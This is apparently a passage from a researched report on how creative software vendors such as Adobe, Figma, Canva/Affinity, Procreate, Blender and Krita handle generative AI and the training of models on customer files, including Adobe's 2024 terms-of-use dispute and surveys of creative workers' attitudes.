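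Vendors can sell subscriptions and credits without training on customers' files. Adobe sells both, and it says it built Firefly without private customer work. Figma's reasons for training have more to do with what it pays for AI. It warns investors in its annual report that it can't control the price or availability of the outside models it uses. Some of the suppliers also compete with it. According to The Decoder, Anthropic provides Figma with AI while building rival products. If Figma can train a model to do routine design jobs, it will pay its suppliers less and depend on them less. Its customers' private files also give it training material that the suppliers don't have.

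The timing complicates this explanation, because Figma began training on users' content in August 2024, before it had introduced AI credits or was using its own models for its design agent. It may have expected to do both, but it wasn't yet earning money from credits when it chose the default.

A one-time price doesn't rule out generative AI either, because a vendor could include a small model that runs on the customer's own computer at no cost to the vendor per use. Savage Interactive's pricing makes it cheaper to refuse generative AI, but didn't force the company to do so.

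### What investors want to see

Adobe now reports a separate figure for products it calls "AI-first". Their annualized recurring revenue, which projects current subscriptions over a full year, passed $650 million in September 2026. That was more than 150% higher than a year earlier, according to Nordqvist's *Adobe revenue rises 13% as its AI subscription business expands* (2026), but only about 2.4% of the $27.5 billion in total recurring revenue given in StockStory's *ADBE Q3 Deep Dive* (2026).

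Investors care about this small part of the business because they want to know whether Adobe can make money from AI. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Adobe Q3 2026* (2026) presented the growth as an answer to "persistent skepticism" on that point. Adobe's executives face the question every quarter, so they would find it very hard to make a pledge like Procreate's.

Investors have been harsher with Figma. Its shares rose above $140 after it went public in July 2025, then fell to about $23 by February 2026, even though, according to Fortune, quarterly revenue had grown 40%. By early November the shares were down about 41% since the start of the year. EconoTimes reported that investors had worried earlier in the year that AI models could threaten Figma's business.

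Figma acknowledges in its annual report that its AI plans may raise investors' expectations and that failing to meet them could harm the company. It has been willing to accept lower profits to compete. According to KSL's *Figma CFO says design platform willing to put margins on the line*, finance chief Praveer Melwani was unsure whether Figma's gross margin would ever return to its peak. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service. Melwani argued that spending on AI would attract users and help Figma compete with OpenAI and Anthropic.

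Stock market pressure can't have directly caused Figma's opt-out default, because Figma announced it more than a year before going public. But the company had private investors, and its planned sale to Adobe had fallen through in 2023, so it may already have been thinking about how it would look to the market, though this is only a guess about its motives.

Shareholders can't easily overrule Figma's management either. The company's annual report warns other shareholders that their influence is limited because chief executive Dylan Field holds so much of the voting power. They can still sell their shares, and a low share price makes it harder to raise money or attract staff who are paid partly in stock, so Field has reasons to consider their views.

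Private companies have pursued AI just as eagerly as public ones. Canva was private when it introduced Magic Studio in 2023. In 2026 it launched its own foundation model for design, a large model it can adapt to many tasks, according to The Next Web's *Figma builds its own AI assistant that can design alongside you* (2026).

Adobe and Autodesk are both listed American companies that sell subscriptions to professionals and large firms, yet they treat customers' files very differently. Investor pressure may help explain why both sell AI, but it doesn't explain this difference.

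### Foundations answer to donors and contributors

The Blender Foundation has no shareholders, but it still needs money. Under its funding policy, it deliberately balances individual and corporate donations so that no donor or group of donors gains too much leverage. A large gift can speed up work that the project has already planned, but it isn't supposed to change the priorities.

Anthropic's patronage tested that policy. Thacker (2026) explained on 29 April that no donor can own or control Blender's code because it is open source. But the foundation discusses its annual grant planning with corporate members, and patrons have contact with its board. So the users who objected had some reason to worry about influence, even though Anthropic would have had no vote.

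By turning the membership into a one-time donation, the foundation gave up income it could have expected in later years. Siddi also promised a stronger process for accepting donations and a public discussion of Blender's position on generative AI. A software company might have waited to see whether its sales fell, but the foundation had to consider contributors as well as donors, because volunteers can stop working on Blender.

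Krita has much less money to lose. In August 2026, Krita Foundation's *The Krita Development Fund* listed 244 individual members, no corporate members, and contributions of $2,843 a month, an average of less than $12 per person. Krita's *Join the new Development Fund!* describes the foundation as completely dependent on donations, though app-store sales separately pay for work on the program.

Krita would lose about $700 a month if a dispute over AI cut the fund's income by a quarter. Some users already think the project is too permissive. In the Krita Artists discussion of the rule against AI plugins, one argued that Krita should condemn all generative AI, including AI that writes code, out of solidarity with other professions.

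Change is also harder when contributors have to agree on it. Krita's contributors disagreed about AI-written code, and earlier about Krita's *Commitment to Empowering Human Artists (CEHA.md)*, which would not have been binding. They would probably find it even harder to agree on adding an image generator. Krita started without generative AI, so disagreement tends to keep it out.

Foundation governance doesn't guarantee this result, because a foundation that got most of its money from AI companies could face pressure to add their products. This is one reason Blender's rule about balancing donations matters.

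### Affinity before and after Canva

Comparing vendors is difficult because they differ in so many ways. Affinity is a better test because the same product changed owners and then changed how it made money.

The British company Serif created Affinity's photo, design and layout programs and sold them with *perpetual licenses*, which let customers pay once and keep using the version they had bought. The blogger Glyn Dewis writes that Canva bought Affinity in March 2024 for $380 million.

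Many customers had chosen Affinity because they disliked Adobe's subscriptions, and they feared that Canva would introduce them. Canva and Affinity responded with four pledges. Digital Synopsis' *Affinity Responds With 4 Bold Pledges After Facing Backlash For Canva Acquisition* quotes their promises to keep the software "fair, transparent, and affordable" and to continue offering perpetual licenses. The Verge Today reported that any subscription would only ever be "an option alongside the perpetual model". The companies also promised to keep Affinity as a standalone suite.

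In early October 2025, Affinity stopped selling its existing versions. At the end of the month, Canva released a free program that combined Affinity's photo, design and layout tools. According to ETCentric's *Affinity by Canva Is a Free Photo, Design and Layout Bundle* (2025), Canva was retiring the perpetual license, and the generative AI features would require a Canva subscription, which started at $120 a year.

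Canva kept some of its promises. Customers can edit a photograph without subscribing, which had been their main concern, and the program is free. But Canva had also promised perpetual licenses for future releases, and it dropped them about 19 months after the purchase. People who bought the old version have a license they paid for, while new users need a Canva account and depend on Canva continuing to give the program away.

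The new arrangement also gave Canva a reason to promote AI. Serif made money by selling copies of Affinity, but Canva gives the program away and benefits when users pay for a subscription. AI tools are a main reason to subscribe, so the free program now helps Canva sell AI. Affinity had previously taken an anti-AI stance, according to ETCentric.

This is the best evidence that ownership and revenue affect whether a vendor sells generative AI, but it is only one case. AI tools also improved a great deal between 2024 and 2025, so Serif might have changed its mind even if it had stayed independent.

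Affinity's change of owner didn't lead to AI training on the files that users keep on their own computers. When the free version came out, Canva's co-founder Cameron Adams promised, "We don't train AI features on your files," according to Digital Camera World's *'There's no catch'*. The promise is easier to believe because Affinity is a desktop application that doesn't need an internet connection, according to Thacker (2025) in *Check out Canva's new, perpetually free Affinity software*, and Canva says it can't access files stored locally.

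When a user uploads work to Canva, their Canva privacy settings determine what the company may do with it. Suppose a photographer edits a client's portrait in the free program, then stores a copy in Canva to share it. Canva still can't access the copy on the laptop, but the photographer has to check those settings to know how Canva may use the uploaded copy.

### Convictions, legal risk and resources

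James Cuda may have rejected generative AI because he thinks it is wrong. The pledge costs Procreate less because it sells its software as a one-time purchase, but Cuda could still be sincere about a decision that suits the business. His views may also have shaped the business, since someone who wants artists to own a simple tool might dislike both subscriptions and AI. In that case, the way Procreate earns money wouldn't be the cause of its AI policy, even though the two go together.

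The best test of a conviction is whether someone keeps to it when doing so loses them money. Blender gave up the prospect of yearly payments from Anthropic, though only after people complained. Procreate would face this test if many artists left for apps with generative tools and Cuda had to choose between the pledge and the company's income.

Legal risk is another possible explanation. It makes sense for Adobe, which sells Firefly to businesses as the safer choice, but it explains less about Figma. In its annual report, Figma acknowledges that it is being sued over the use of customers' data for AI training, and warns that such cases could force it to change its products. Yet the default on its cheaper plans was still the same in September 2026. Figma may expect to win, or it may think the data is worth the risk.

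Some vendors can't afford to build an image generator. Training a model like Freepik's F Lite would cost about $180,000 at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, and Krita's development fund would need more than five years to collect that much. A lack of money explains why Krita hasn't built its own generator, but not why it refuses to include one, since it could add a free model made by someone else and it trained its sketch-cleaning tool with outside help.

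Access to other training data may best explain why the vendors' policies on private files differ. Adobe and Canva have large collections of pictures and design elements from outside contributors, and both have promised not to train generative models on private work without permission. Figma and Autodesk have no comparable supply of the complex project files they need, and both turn training on by default for at least some customers. This is a correlation among only four companies, so a policy change at one of them could undo it.

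Adobe doesn't fully fit this explanation either. It has promised not to train generative AI on the layered Photoshop files in its cloud, even though stock pictures can't fully replace them. Adobe has advertised Firefly as the fair alternative for years, so it would have more to lose than Figma if it started training on private files.

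## Adobe's 2024 terms of use and how users read them

On 18 June 2024, after two weeks of protest, Adobe changed its terms of use to promise that it would not train generative AI on customers' private files. The protest began when customers read an earlier update to the terms as permission to train on their work. Adobe's executives had been denying for well over a year that the company did this, but it had not put that commitment in the terms.

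### An earlier dispute over one setting

Many customers had heard a similar denial in January 2023, when people on social media shared a screenshot of an Adobe privacy setting called content analysis. Adobe wrote beside the setting that it might study customers' files with "techniques such as machine learning" to improve its products, according to TechRadar's *Adobe is almost definitely using your content to train AI*. Customers who objected had to opt out. Krita's team commented "ew" when it joined the complaints.

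Adobe had offered a similar setting for years, although TechRadar presented this one as a recent addition. In 2017 Adobe told customers who objected to such analysis to clear a box marked "Yes, allow my content to be analyzed by Adobe using machine learning techniques". By 2023 the public had seen image generators, so similar wording was much more worrying.

Scott Belsky, then Adobe's chief product officer, said in Bloomberg's *Adobe says customer data not used to train AI amidst criticism* (2023) that the company had never trained a generative model on anything in its storage, "Not once." He called the reaction a "wake-up call" and said, "We have to be very explicit about these things." Adobe was preparing a more specific policy. Belsky's denial did not rule out future training, and the company would need to explain itself clearly if it ever let people opt in to generative training.

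Adobe released the first test version of Firefly two months later. That December, Adobe's help page on content analysis still contained the sentence about using customers' pooled content to "train our algorithms". This didn't contradict Belsky, who had denied only training generative AI, but worried illustrators could see that only if they knew the difference between generative AI and other machine learning.

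Adobe has since removed the sentence. On a later version of the page, Adobe writes that it combines customers' content "before using it to improve our products and services", and describes its edits as clarifications. The new sentence is easier to read but less informative, because customers can't tell from it whether the improvement involves training a model.

### The pop-up

Adobe revised its terms again on 17 February 2024, and few people noticed. Its 2022 terms allowed it to announce a change just by updating the date at the top. In the first week of June, it began requiring customers to accept the revised terms through a pop-up. Thacker (2024) writes in *Adobe updates its Terms of Use following artist backlash* that this was the first sign for many customers that Adobe could access their work, and that Adobe didn't explain in the pop-up why it would.

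Adobe wrote in the pop-up that it had "clarified that we may access your content through both automated and manual methods". Anyone who closed the window without accepting would lose access to Adobe's apps. Creative Bloq's *Photoshop users have serious questions over new terms of use* describes someone who opens Photoshop with a deadline and has to agree before starting work. A freelancer in that position had no time to ask a lawyer or a client.

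People who followed the link found a clause allowing Adobe's automated systems to analyze their content with machine learning. VentureBeat reported that many read the wording as an admission that Adobe was watching them and training AI on their work, including confidential client work. According to TechSpot (2024), Sam Santala, a video game concept artist, complained that Adobe was claiming "full access" even to material under non-disclosure agreements. The film director Duncan Jones also criticized the terms in an X post he later deleted.

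Users who thought the 2024 terms let Adobe train Firefly on their work made a reasonable mistake. Firefly was by then Adobe's most prominent machine learning product, and no sentence in the terms ruled out such training.

### Two weeks of explanations

Adobe first told journalists, "This policy has been in place for many years." AppleInsider wrote in *Adobe has clarified controversial shrinkwrap license terms* that this statement "poured gasoline on the fire". Customers had just discovered that Adobe's staff might look at their files, so hearing that this had been true for years did not reassure them.

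On 6 June Adobe published a blog post comparing the old and new wording. Adobe said the update was about moderation, and that it had added more human review because of the growth of generative AI. It denied training Firefly on customers' content and said it would never take ownership of their work. But it also wrote that it needed a license "solely for the purpose of operating or improving the services and software". The word "solely" doesn't limit the license much, since adding an image generator to Photoshop could count as improving the software.

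Belsky, by then chief strategy officer, conceded on X that the pop-up's summary was "unclear" but said Adobe had had a similar provision "for over a decade", according to ITPro.

Complaints continued, and on 10 June Belsky and Dana Rao, Adobe's general counsel, published a second statement. They repeated that Adobe had never trained generative AI on customer content and admitted that it should have modernized its terms sooner. PetaPixel's *Adobe Revising Terms of Use to Clarify Content Licensing, AI, and Privacy* (2024) quotes their view that companies holding customers' work should declare their policies "not just publicly, but in their legally binding Terms of Use". Until then, Adobe had declared its policy publicly but not in its terms. Two days later Rao told Coyer and Soni in an interview for *Adobe Responds to AI Fears With Plans for Updated Legal Terms* (2024), "The legal terms have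 to evolve, too."

Adobe published the new terms on 18 June. In PetaPixel's *Adobe's Terms of Use Controversy Provided an Opportunity to Improve*, Belsky said that people "were justifiably concerned" but that their worst fears were unfounded. He also said that Adobe's employees had known what the company did with customers' content. But in Axios' *Adobe codifies pledge not to train AI on customer data*, he acknowledged that Adobe's own staff had also been confused. If employees couldn't follow the policy, customers were unlikely to understand it from a pop-up.

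### The old clauses and the new ones

The left column uses the February access clause, which VentureBeat reproduced in full, and Adobe's description of the license in its 6 June post. The right column gives the rewritten terms as they stood in August 2026.

| Subject | Before the rewrite | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Who may look at files | Adobe may use "automated and manual methods", for example to handle support requests, fraud or breaches of its terms | Staff may review cloud files in four listed circumstances |
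| Files on the customer's own computer | The access clause makes no distinction | "we do not scan or review your Content" |
| Analysis to improve products | Automated systems may use "techniques such as machine learning" | Adobe may analyze cloud files, subject to the customer's right to opt out |
| License | One license for "operating or improving" the software | One license to operate the service and a separate one for Content Analytics |
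| Generative AI | No promise about customers' work | No training on customers' work, except submissions to Adobe Stock |

In the old clause, Adobe introduced its reasons for looking at files with "for example", so it could have had others. Adobe said it would access content "only in limited ways, and only as permitted by law", but customers couldn't tell from this what the limits were. The rewritten clause lists four situations in which a person may review a customer's work: when the customer requests a review, when the work is public, when the work is flagged as illegal or abusive, and when the customer joins a beta or improvement program.

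According to Adobe's help page, staff may also look at what remains, such as the outline of an object in a photograph, after software has removed the customer's material and any identifying features. Adobe might argue that an outline is no longer the customer's content, but someone who read only the contract wouldn't know that staff may look at it.

Splitting the license made a bigger difference, because Adobe can no longer rely on one permission both to show a customer a thumbnail and to improve its products.

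GameFromScratch, a game-development site, thought almost none of the dispute would have happened if Adobe had offered the plain-English summaries in its new terms from the start. The summaries aren't legally binding, but Adobe repeated the promise about generative AI in the binding clauses beside them.

### What the promise covers

The main sentence on AI training in Adobe's 2024 terms is "We will not use your Local or Cloud Content to train generative AI models", followed by an exception for Adobe Stock. Local Content is anything stored on the customer's device, and Cloud Content is anything the customer uploads to Adobe's servers or makes with its cloud-based services. Together, they cover nearly all the work a customer does in Adobe's software.

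Adobe defines content to include whatever a customer imports, even if it belongs to someone else. When a retoucher opens a client's unreleased product photographs in Photoshop, Adobe's promise about AI training covers those photographs too.

Adobe has kept the sentence for more than two years. It appears word for word in the terms of 18 June 2024 and in the version dated 3 October 2025, which was still current in August 2026. Adobe's spring 2026 revision of that version only removed a stray letter from a list of company names.

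### What the promise leaves out

Adobe's promise not to train Firefly on users' work has one written exception, which covers content that contributors submit to Adobe Stock. An illustrator who sells a flattened picture there but keeps the layered Photoshop file private has given Adobe only the flattened picture for Firefly. The promise still protects the layered file, from which a model would learn more about how the picture was made.

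Adobe's promise concerns only generative models, so it doesn't cover content analysis. Personal customers can turn the analysis off without losing any features, but Adobe warns that this doesn't help when they aren't logged in. Opting out also has no effect on work submitted through a feedback form, a user study or the Photoshop Improvement Program, which collects images people edit and uses them to improve machine-learning features.

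The content analysis opt-out doesn't apply to beta versions, but the generative AI promise has no exception for them. On a plain reading, Adobe may study a tester's painting and have a person look at it, but may not train Firefly on it. If Adobe has given a tester a separate agreement, that would replace the standard beta rules.

Two smaller gaps could matter to particular professionals. The feedback clause says Adobe may use suggestions for its own business purposes, and it counts "examples involving your Content" as feedback. A designer who attaches a client's file to a feature request might therefore be letting Adobe use that file too. Adobe also excludes uploaded fonts from its definition of content, so the promise doesn't cover a type designer's unreleased typeface. The type designer still has some protection, because the permission Adobe asks for over fonts covers hosting and displaying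 them for the customer's own use.

Models from other companies, as described earlier, fall under Adobe's separate clause on third-party services.

### Had nothing really changed?

Adobe said in its defense that its practice had not changed and only its wording was out of date. The history of the terms supports much of this, and people who thought Adobe had just seized new rights over their work were wrong. In June 2018, years before Firefly, Adobe reserved the right to analyze customers' content with machine learning and took a license for "operating or improving" its services. The February 2024 change to the access clause was small. Adobe had written in 2022 that it "will only access, view, or listen to" content in limited ways. It replaced "will only" with "may" and added the phrase about automated and manual methods, but kept the limits.

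Adobe told Creative Bloq on the first day that nothing had changed in practice, but this claim was less accurate. On 6 June, Adobe said it had added more human moderation to its review of "content submissions". It may have meant mostly work that people submit for publication, in which case private files weren't affected. But customers had complained specifically about people looking at their files, and Adobe was telling them both that nothing had changed and that more people were reviewing content.

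Critics argued more convincingly that a company's account of what it does today doesn't limit what its contract allows it to do next year. A permission to improve software could cover products that nobody had imagined in 2018. Adobe had already trained Firefly on stock pictures that people had uploaded under older contracts, and maintained that those contracts allowed it. Customers who knew this had good reason to worry about broad wording in another Adobe contract.

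In the 10 June statement, Belsky and Rao promised that the new terms would cover only "activities we know we need to do now and in the immediate future", which suggests that the existing terms covered more.

It's unclear whether Adobe's 2018 license would have let it train generative AI on users' work, had it tried. The license let Adobe use content "as needed in response to user driven actions", such as storing or sharing a file. A customer's lawyer could have argued that saving a file isn't a request to have it used for training, while Adobe's lawyer could have pointed to the word "improving" in the license's next sentence.

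Adobe probably had not trained a generative model on customers' private files, as it said, but its critics were right about the wording of its terms. The conclusion about training relies heavily on Adobe's word. No contrary evidence emerged during the dispute, but customers had no way to look for any.

### WeTransfer repeats the pattern

A similar dispute broke out in July 2025 at WeTransfer, a service many creative professionals use to send large files to clients, over new terms due to take effect in August. Digital Camera World's *Is WeTransfer using your photos to train AI?* (2025) reproduces the disputed clause. It gave WeTransfer a perpetual license to use customers' files without compensation for purposes that included improving "machine learning models that enhance our content moderation process", and for "new technologies or services".

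Illustrators and actors threatened to leave WeTransfer over a clause in its terms. A spokeswoman said that the company didn't use any form of AI to process customers' content, according to BBC News' *WeTransfer says files not used to train AI after backlash*. WeTransfer replaced the clause on 15 July.

WeTransfer's customers had read their contract more accurately than Adobe's had, because WeTransfer's terms explicitly mentioned improving models, while Adobe's clause was about analyzing files with machine learning. WeTransfer said it had wanted to "include the possibility of using AI to improve content moderation", a much more modest aim than training an image generator. But it was still asking permission for a use it did not yet have, as critics suspected Adobe of doing.

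WeTransfer's first correction was also weaker than Adobe's. The replacement clause removed the words "machine learning" but didn't prohibit the practice, and it let WeTransfer use content for "operating, developing, and improving the Service." Adobe's customers had distrusted the same broad word, "improving." Digital Camera World was therefore too generous in concluding that people could now use the service without worrying about AI training. By August 2026, the page carrying WeTransfer's *Terms of Service* (2026) opened with "Your content isn't used to train AI."

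The file-storage company Dropbox had to make a similar denial in December 2023, as did the workplace messaging service Slack in 2024. These companies differ in what they sell and how they treat files, so resentment of Adobe can't be the whole explanation. All four were asking customers to accept or keep using a service whose terms they couldn't negotiate, at a time when AI companies badly wanted data.

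### Which part of trust failed

Adobe mostly treated the dispute as a failure of communication. In the model of trust introduced earlier, that is closest to a lack of *ability*, since on this view the company meant well but wrote badly. The muddled pop-up and the confusion among its staff support this account. But customers weren't accusing Adobe of being unable to keep files safe, and poor drafting alone doesn't explain why so many of them rejected its corrections.

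Users doubted Adobe's *benevolence* before the pop-up appeared. Thacker attributes part of the hostility to Adobe's role in moving the computer graphics industry to subscription-only software. The day before the new terms appeared, the US Justice Department sued Adobe, alleging that it made subscriptions too hard to cancel. Customers who already believed Adobe put revenue ahead of their interests were likely to choose the worse of two possible readings of the terms.

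Adobe failed most clearly on *integrity*, because it hadn't done what it said it would. In January 2023, Belsky had promised to be "very explicit". Thirteen months later, Adobe rewrote the clause on access to customers' content. It knew what customers feared, but still didn't put its promise about generative AI in the terms. It then required customers to accept the new terms before they could open their files. This was a failure of integrity even if Adobe kept every private picture out of Firefly.

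The clearer terms didn't immediately restore trust. Two days after the rewrite, Thacker counted more than 500 replies to Adobe's announcement on X, most of them negative. Many people thought the change had come too late, and some didn't believe it. People who reply to a company's posts during a dispute aren't a fair sample of its customers. But the disbelief makes sense if users doubted Adobe's integrity, because clearer terms won't reassure someone who expects the company to break them.

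Adobe has changed how it prepares its terms. Its chief privacy officer, Nubiaa Shabaka, said in Bloomberg Government's *Privacy, AI Fears Jolt Companies to Rewrite Legal Terms of Use* that the company wants community members to read new wording before its release, to catch "unintended consequences". An illustrator who saw the February 2024 draft would probably have asked why it made no promise about generative AI.

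## Whether professionals change tools, and what they object to

An illustrator who dislikes how Adobe treats customers' files can cancel the subscription, or complain and keep paying. The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), called the first response *exit* and the second *voice*. When customers leave, a company loses money but doesn't learn why from the cancellations. It can learn what went wrong from complaints, but it can also ignore them if it expects the people complaining to stay.

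Photographers were complaining to Adobe about AI before its 2024 terms caused an uproar. That May, the American Society of Media Photographers accused the company of a "shocking dismissal of photography". PetaPixel's *ASMP Calls Out Adobe for Its ‘Shocking Dismissal of Photography’* (2024) quotes the society's appeal on behalf of photographers who use Adobe's products: "we ask you to do better". Palmer (2025), a photojournalist and long-time Adobe user, asked for a version of Photoshop without AI, "a trustworthy, no-nonsense tool to edit images, not fabricate them". Neither the society nor Palmer announced that they would stop using Adobe's products.

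### What surveys of creative workers found

Surveys can show how common such objections are, but the results depend heavily on who answers. Adobe (2025) and The Harris Poll surveyed people who publish online at least a few times a month, most of them emerging or semi-professional creators. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed visual artists, about three quarters of whom made their living mainly from art. The table also includes Adobe's *How creatives are thinking about AI* (2026) and *The state of the creative industry 2026* (2026), a survey by the online design magazine Creative Boom.

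| Survey | Who answered | Use of AI | Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe, September 2025 | Over 16,000 creators in eight countries, mostly not full-time professionals | 86% use generative AI for creative work | 69% worry about AI training on their content without permission |
| Jiang and colleagues, October 2025 to January 2026 | 378 professional visual artists, mostly in North America and Europe | 85% never use generative AI in their work | 99% dislike generative AI |
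| Adobe, published June 2026 | Nearly 2,000 professionals and other creatives in the US, UK and Japan | 38% use AI daily | 86% say AI has been positive for their work |
| Creative Boom, 2026 | 882 creative professionals, mainly in the UK and US | 86% use AI tools in their work | 10% think AI's overall effect on the industry is positive |

Jiang and colleagues and Creative Boom both surveyed professionals, so the wide gap between their results on AI use doesn't come from including hobbyists. Recruitment probably explains some of it. Jiang, who also works as an illustrator, found participants at a convention and through other artists' contacts and social media posts, and the invitation described a study of AI's effects on the workplace. The researchers acknowledge that this may have attracted people with strong negative views. The surveys also used different terms. Creative Boom asked about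 "AI tools" and Jiang's team asked about generative AI, so a designer who only uses AI to remove backgrounds could count as a user in the first survey but not the second.

Adobe's 2026 survey shows some reluctance about AI among professionals, even though Adobe has an interest in finding that people like it. Half of the professionals were excited about AI, while 84% were optimistic about their careers. Among those with six to nine years of experience, the most enthusiastic group, 54% were excited about AI, compared with 63% of US creators who earn money from their work.

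Worry about training doesn't keep most creators away from AI. In Adobe's 2025 survey, 69% were worried about training and 86% used generative AI, so at least 55% were worried but used it. Only 28% said that not knowing how a model was trained was a barrier to adopting a tool, while high cost and unreliable results were each named more often. When Adobe (2026) surveyed creators again, 75% described AI as integrated into or essential to their work.

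Creative workers who use AI don't necessarily approve of it, though. Creative Boom concluded that they are adopting it because they feel they have to. None of these surveys gives the number of people who have cancelled a program over its maker's training policy, which would best show whether people act on their beliefs.

### Consent, pay and disclosure

Interviews give a better idea of what people would accept. Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues interviewed 20 creative workers, seven of them artists or designers, for *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025). Almost all wanted companies to ask before training on their work, and all wanted payment. Many employees thought their salary was enough while they worked for the company, but wanted more if it kept using their work after they left.

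Employees also tended to be less attached to their work than freelancers were. One product designer didn't mind an AI model learning from designs made for an employer, but said of personal projects, "I would be mad." If other designers feel the same way, freelancers are the most likely to object, and they tend to use Figma's cheaper plans, where training is on by default.

Some of the people Kyi and colleagues interviewed would reconsider their consent as AI improved. One software engineer was comfortable with training while the tools were weak, but would be much more reluctant if those tools could threaten future jobs. A vendor that asks once and relies on the answer for years could be training on the work of people who would now refuse.

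Artists agree more about disclosure than about pay. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) reports the answers of about 250 artists, 81% of whom thought developers should have to disclose in detail what they train on. Asked what payment would be fair, 22% wanted none as long as nobody used the model for profit, 20% would donate their work freely, 25% chose some form of revenue sharing, and 9% preferred a flat fee. A vendor could meet the demand for disclosure by publishing a list of its sources, but no single payment scheme would suit most of these artists.

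Concern also varies by profession. In Adobe's 2026 survey, 48.2% of illustrators and artists were concerned about AI training on artists' work without consent, compared with 32.3% of video professionals. Beside the chart of these figures, Adobe writes that "a strong majority" of even active AI users oppose such training. The claim and the chart are hard to reconcile unless the chart counts only the strongest answers, so the ranking of professions is more useful than the percentages.

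Beginners care about consent as well. In *Exploring Opportunities to Support Novice Visual Artists' Inspiration and Ideation* (2025), novice artists said their willingness to use built-in AI features depended on whether the people whose work trained those features had given permission and been paid.

### What sales figures can show

Adobe's accounts show no sign that customers left in large numbers after the dispute over its terms in June 2024. The dispute came at the start of the financial quarter that ended on 30 August, when Adobe reported revenue of $5.41 billion, 11% more than a year earlier. Year-on-year growth in the previous quarter had been 10%.

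These figures could hide a fairly large protest. Creative Cloud, Adobe's main software package, reportedly has 33 million subscribers (Shibu, *Adobe Says Creators 'Need to Embrace' AI*). If one in a hundred had left, Adobe would have lost 330,000 customers, but new customers and higher prices could easily have offset that loss.

Price rises make it even harder to tell from later revenue figures whether subscribers left. In June 2025 Adobe raised the monthly price of its full package for individuals in North America from $59.99 to $69.99 and included more AI. At the new price, it could lose one in seven of those subscribers and still collect the same revenue.

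People who do leave may have reasons other than AI training. Glyn Dewis' *Who is Photoshop for now?* objects to paying per use for AI edits, after twenty years of editing without "a bill running in the corner of the screen". In Adobe's accounts, a subscriber who cancelled over per-use charges would look the same as one who cancelled over training or one who was tired of new AI buttons.

Figma's revenue is even weaker evidence about freelancers. Its 40% growth by early 2026 came after content training began, but if 10,000 freelancers paying $200 a year had left in protest, Figma would have lost only $2 million, less than 0.2% of its 2025 revenue. Customers could also turn training off without leaving. The share of teams that did so would measure objections better than cancellations do, but Figma hasn't published it.

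It's just as hard to tell whether refusing AI attracts customers. Savage Interactive hasn't published sales figures that would show the effect of Procreate's pledge. Even a jump in sales could have come from new features or from students buying iPads for the school year. Existing owners had already paid for the app, so their approval of the pledge wouldn't appear in sales. An illustrator could also buy Procreate and keep Photoshop, so a sale doesn't necessarily mean a switch.

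Figures for other alternatives have similar problems. Krita's development fund is still small, so anger at Adobe hasn't brought it many regular donors. But people can use Krita without donating. Affinity downloads would be misleading because Canva made the program free in the same release that offered generative AI to subscribers.

There is some direct evidence that people stop using software over AI training. One illustrator told Jiang and colleagues that they had "dropped Adobe" completely because they feared the company would train AI on a client's work. Adobe's terms have ruled out generative training on private files since June 2024, so this illustrator either didn't know about the promise or didn't believe it. The researchers don't say how many others had done the same.

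### Why angry customers stay

Many professionals don't choose their own software. An employee at an advertising agency uses what the agency buys, and a freelancer whose clients ask for layered Photoshop files has to supply them. Jiang and colleagues heard from artists whose managers pressed them to use AI, so these artists were unlikely to persuade the same managers to drop Adobe because its software has too much AI.

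Suppose a retoucher who can choose their own software leaves Photoshop after ten years. Other programs can open many Photoshop files, but some adjustments and text effects may not survive. The retoucher has to check old projects whenever a client wants a change, learn new shortcuts, replace plug-ins and rebuild automated steps. If this takes 40 hours that the retoucher could have billed at $50 an hour, switching costs $2,000 in lost income. Even if the new program is free, the $70 a month saved on Adobe's subscription would take more than two years to cover that.

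Figma users depend even more on their colleagues. A designer can't easily switch tools alone when the whole team edits the same files and shares a library of buttons and menus. The team would have to switch together, probably in the middle of a project.

Cancellation fees are another obstacle to switching. When the US Justice Department sued Adobe in June 2024, customers who paid monthly for an annual plan and left early owed half of their remaining payments. Someone paying $60 a month with eight months left would have owed $240 for leaving in protest. They could avoid the fee by waiting until the renewal date, but much of the anger may have faded by then, since Adobe published its clearer terms within two weeks.

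Artists who leave also can't be sure the next vendor will keep its policy. Someone who moved to Affinity in 2023 because it opposed AI was using a program owned by Canva a year later.

People can also protest without leaving. A graphic designer told Jiang and colleagues, "I haven't updated my Photoshop in ages", and described having to keep turning off new features. Adobe still has this designer's subscription, but it may lose their goodwill and perhaps some income from AI credits.

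Vendors have sometimes responded to complaints before they visibly lost customers, as Celsys and Adobe did. Hirschman argued that complaints work better when customers can credibly threaten to leave. Comic artists could have put off buying the next version of Clip Studio Paint, so Celsys had reason to act before any drop in sales.

### Where training data does affect choices

Switching AI generators is much easier than switching editing programs. An artist can try a different generator right away, without converting files or asking an employer. In Adobe's 2025 survey, 60% of creators had used more than one generative tool in the previous three months.

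Training data seems to matter more in these choices. One artist told Jiang and colleagues about trying the image generators Midjourney and NightCafe, then stopping after learning that the tools used art without permission. Creative workers interviewed by Kyi and colleagues, particularly those in design and visual art, preferred generators trained on licensed or public-domain images, and Firefly was the example given.

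Adobe's training policy may therefore help it win users for Firefly, even though fear of AI training drove at least one illustrator away from its software. The evidence for both effects comes from small numbers of people. But a training policy would plausibly influence someone choosing a new generator more than someone with ten years of Photoshop files.

### The New York Times and Photoshop 2027

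In November 2026, The New York Times emailed its freelance photographers, instructing them not to use Photoshop 2027 or later updates on assignments for the paper. Its reasons had little to do with AI training. A photographer posted the email online on 24 November, and a Times spokesperson confirmed the instruction, according to *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026). Januschewsky (2026), in *Photoshop 2027*, describes the instruction as provisional.

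Slashdot's *NYT Warns Photographers Not To Update Photoshop Over AI Features* (2026) quotes the newspaper's two concerns, that the new features use AI "in ways that may not be apparent to users" and that they "can result in metadata identifying photographs as AI-generated". Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the picture.

Adobe began adding labels to this metadata across its apps in August 2026, using an open standard called C2PA. On its help page about labeling, Adobe says its apps attach a label automatically when someone uses a qualifying generative tool. Adobe says customers can't turn this off because new laws in California and the EU require it. The label may record which app and model the person used, when they used them, and whether AI generated the whole picture or modified it.

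Adobe says that traditional AI features don't trigger the label, but photographers may not know which features are generative. Generative Fill is easy to recognize, but the Remove tool feels like ordinary retouching, and the Crop tool can, depending on its settings, fill space beyond the edge of a picture with generated material. Januschewsky searched Adobe's site for a complete list of the tools that trigger a label and couldn't find one.

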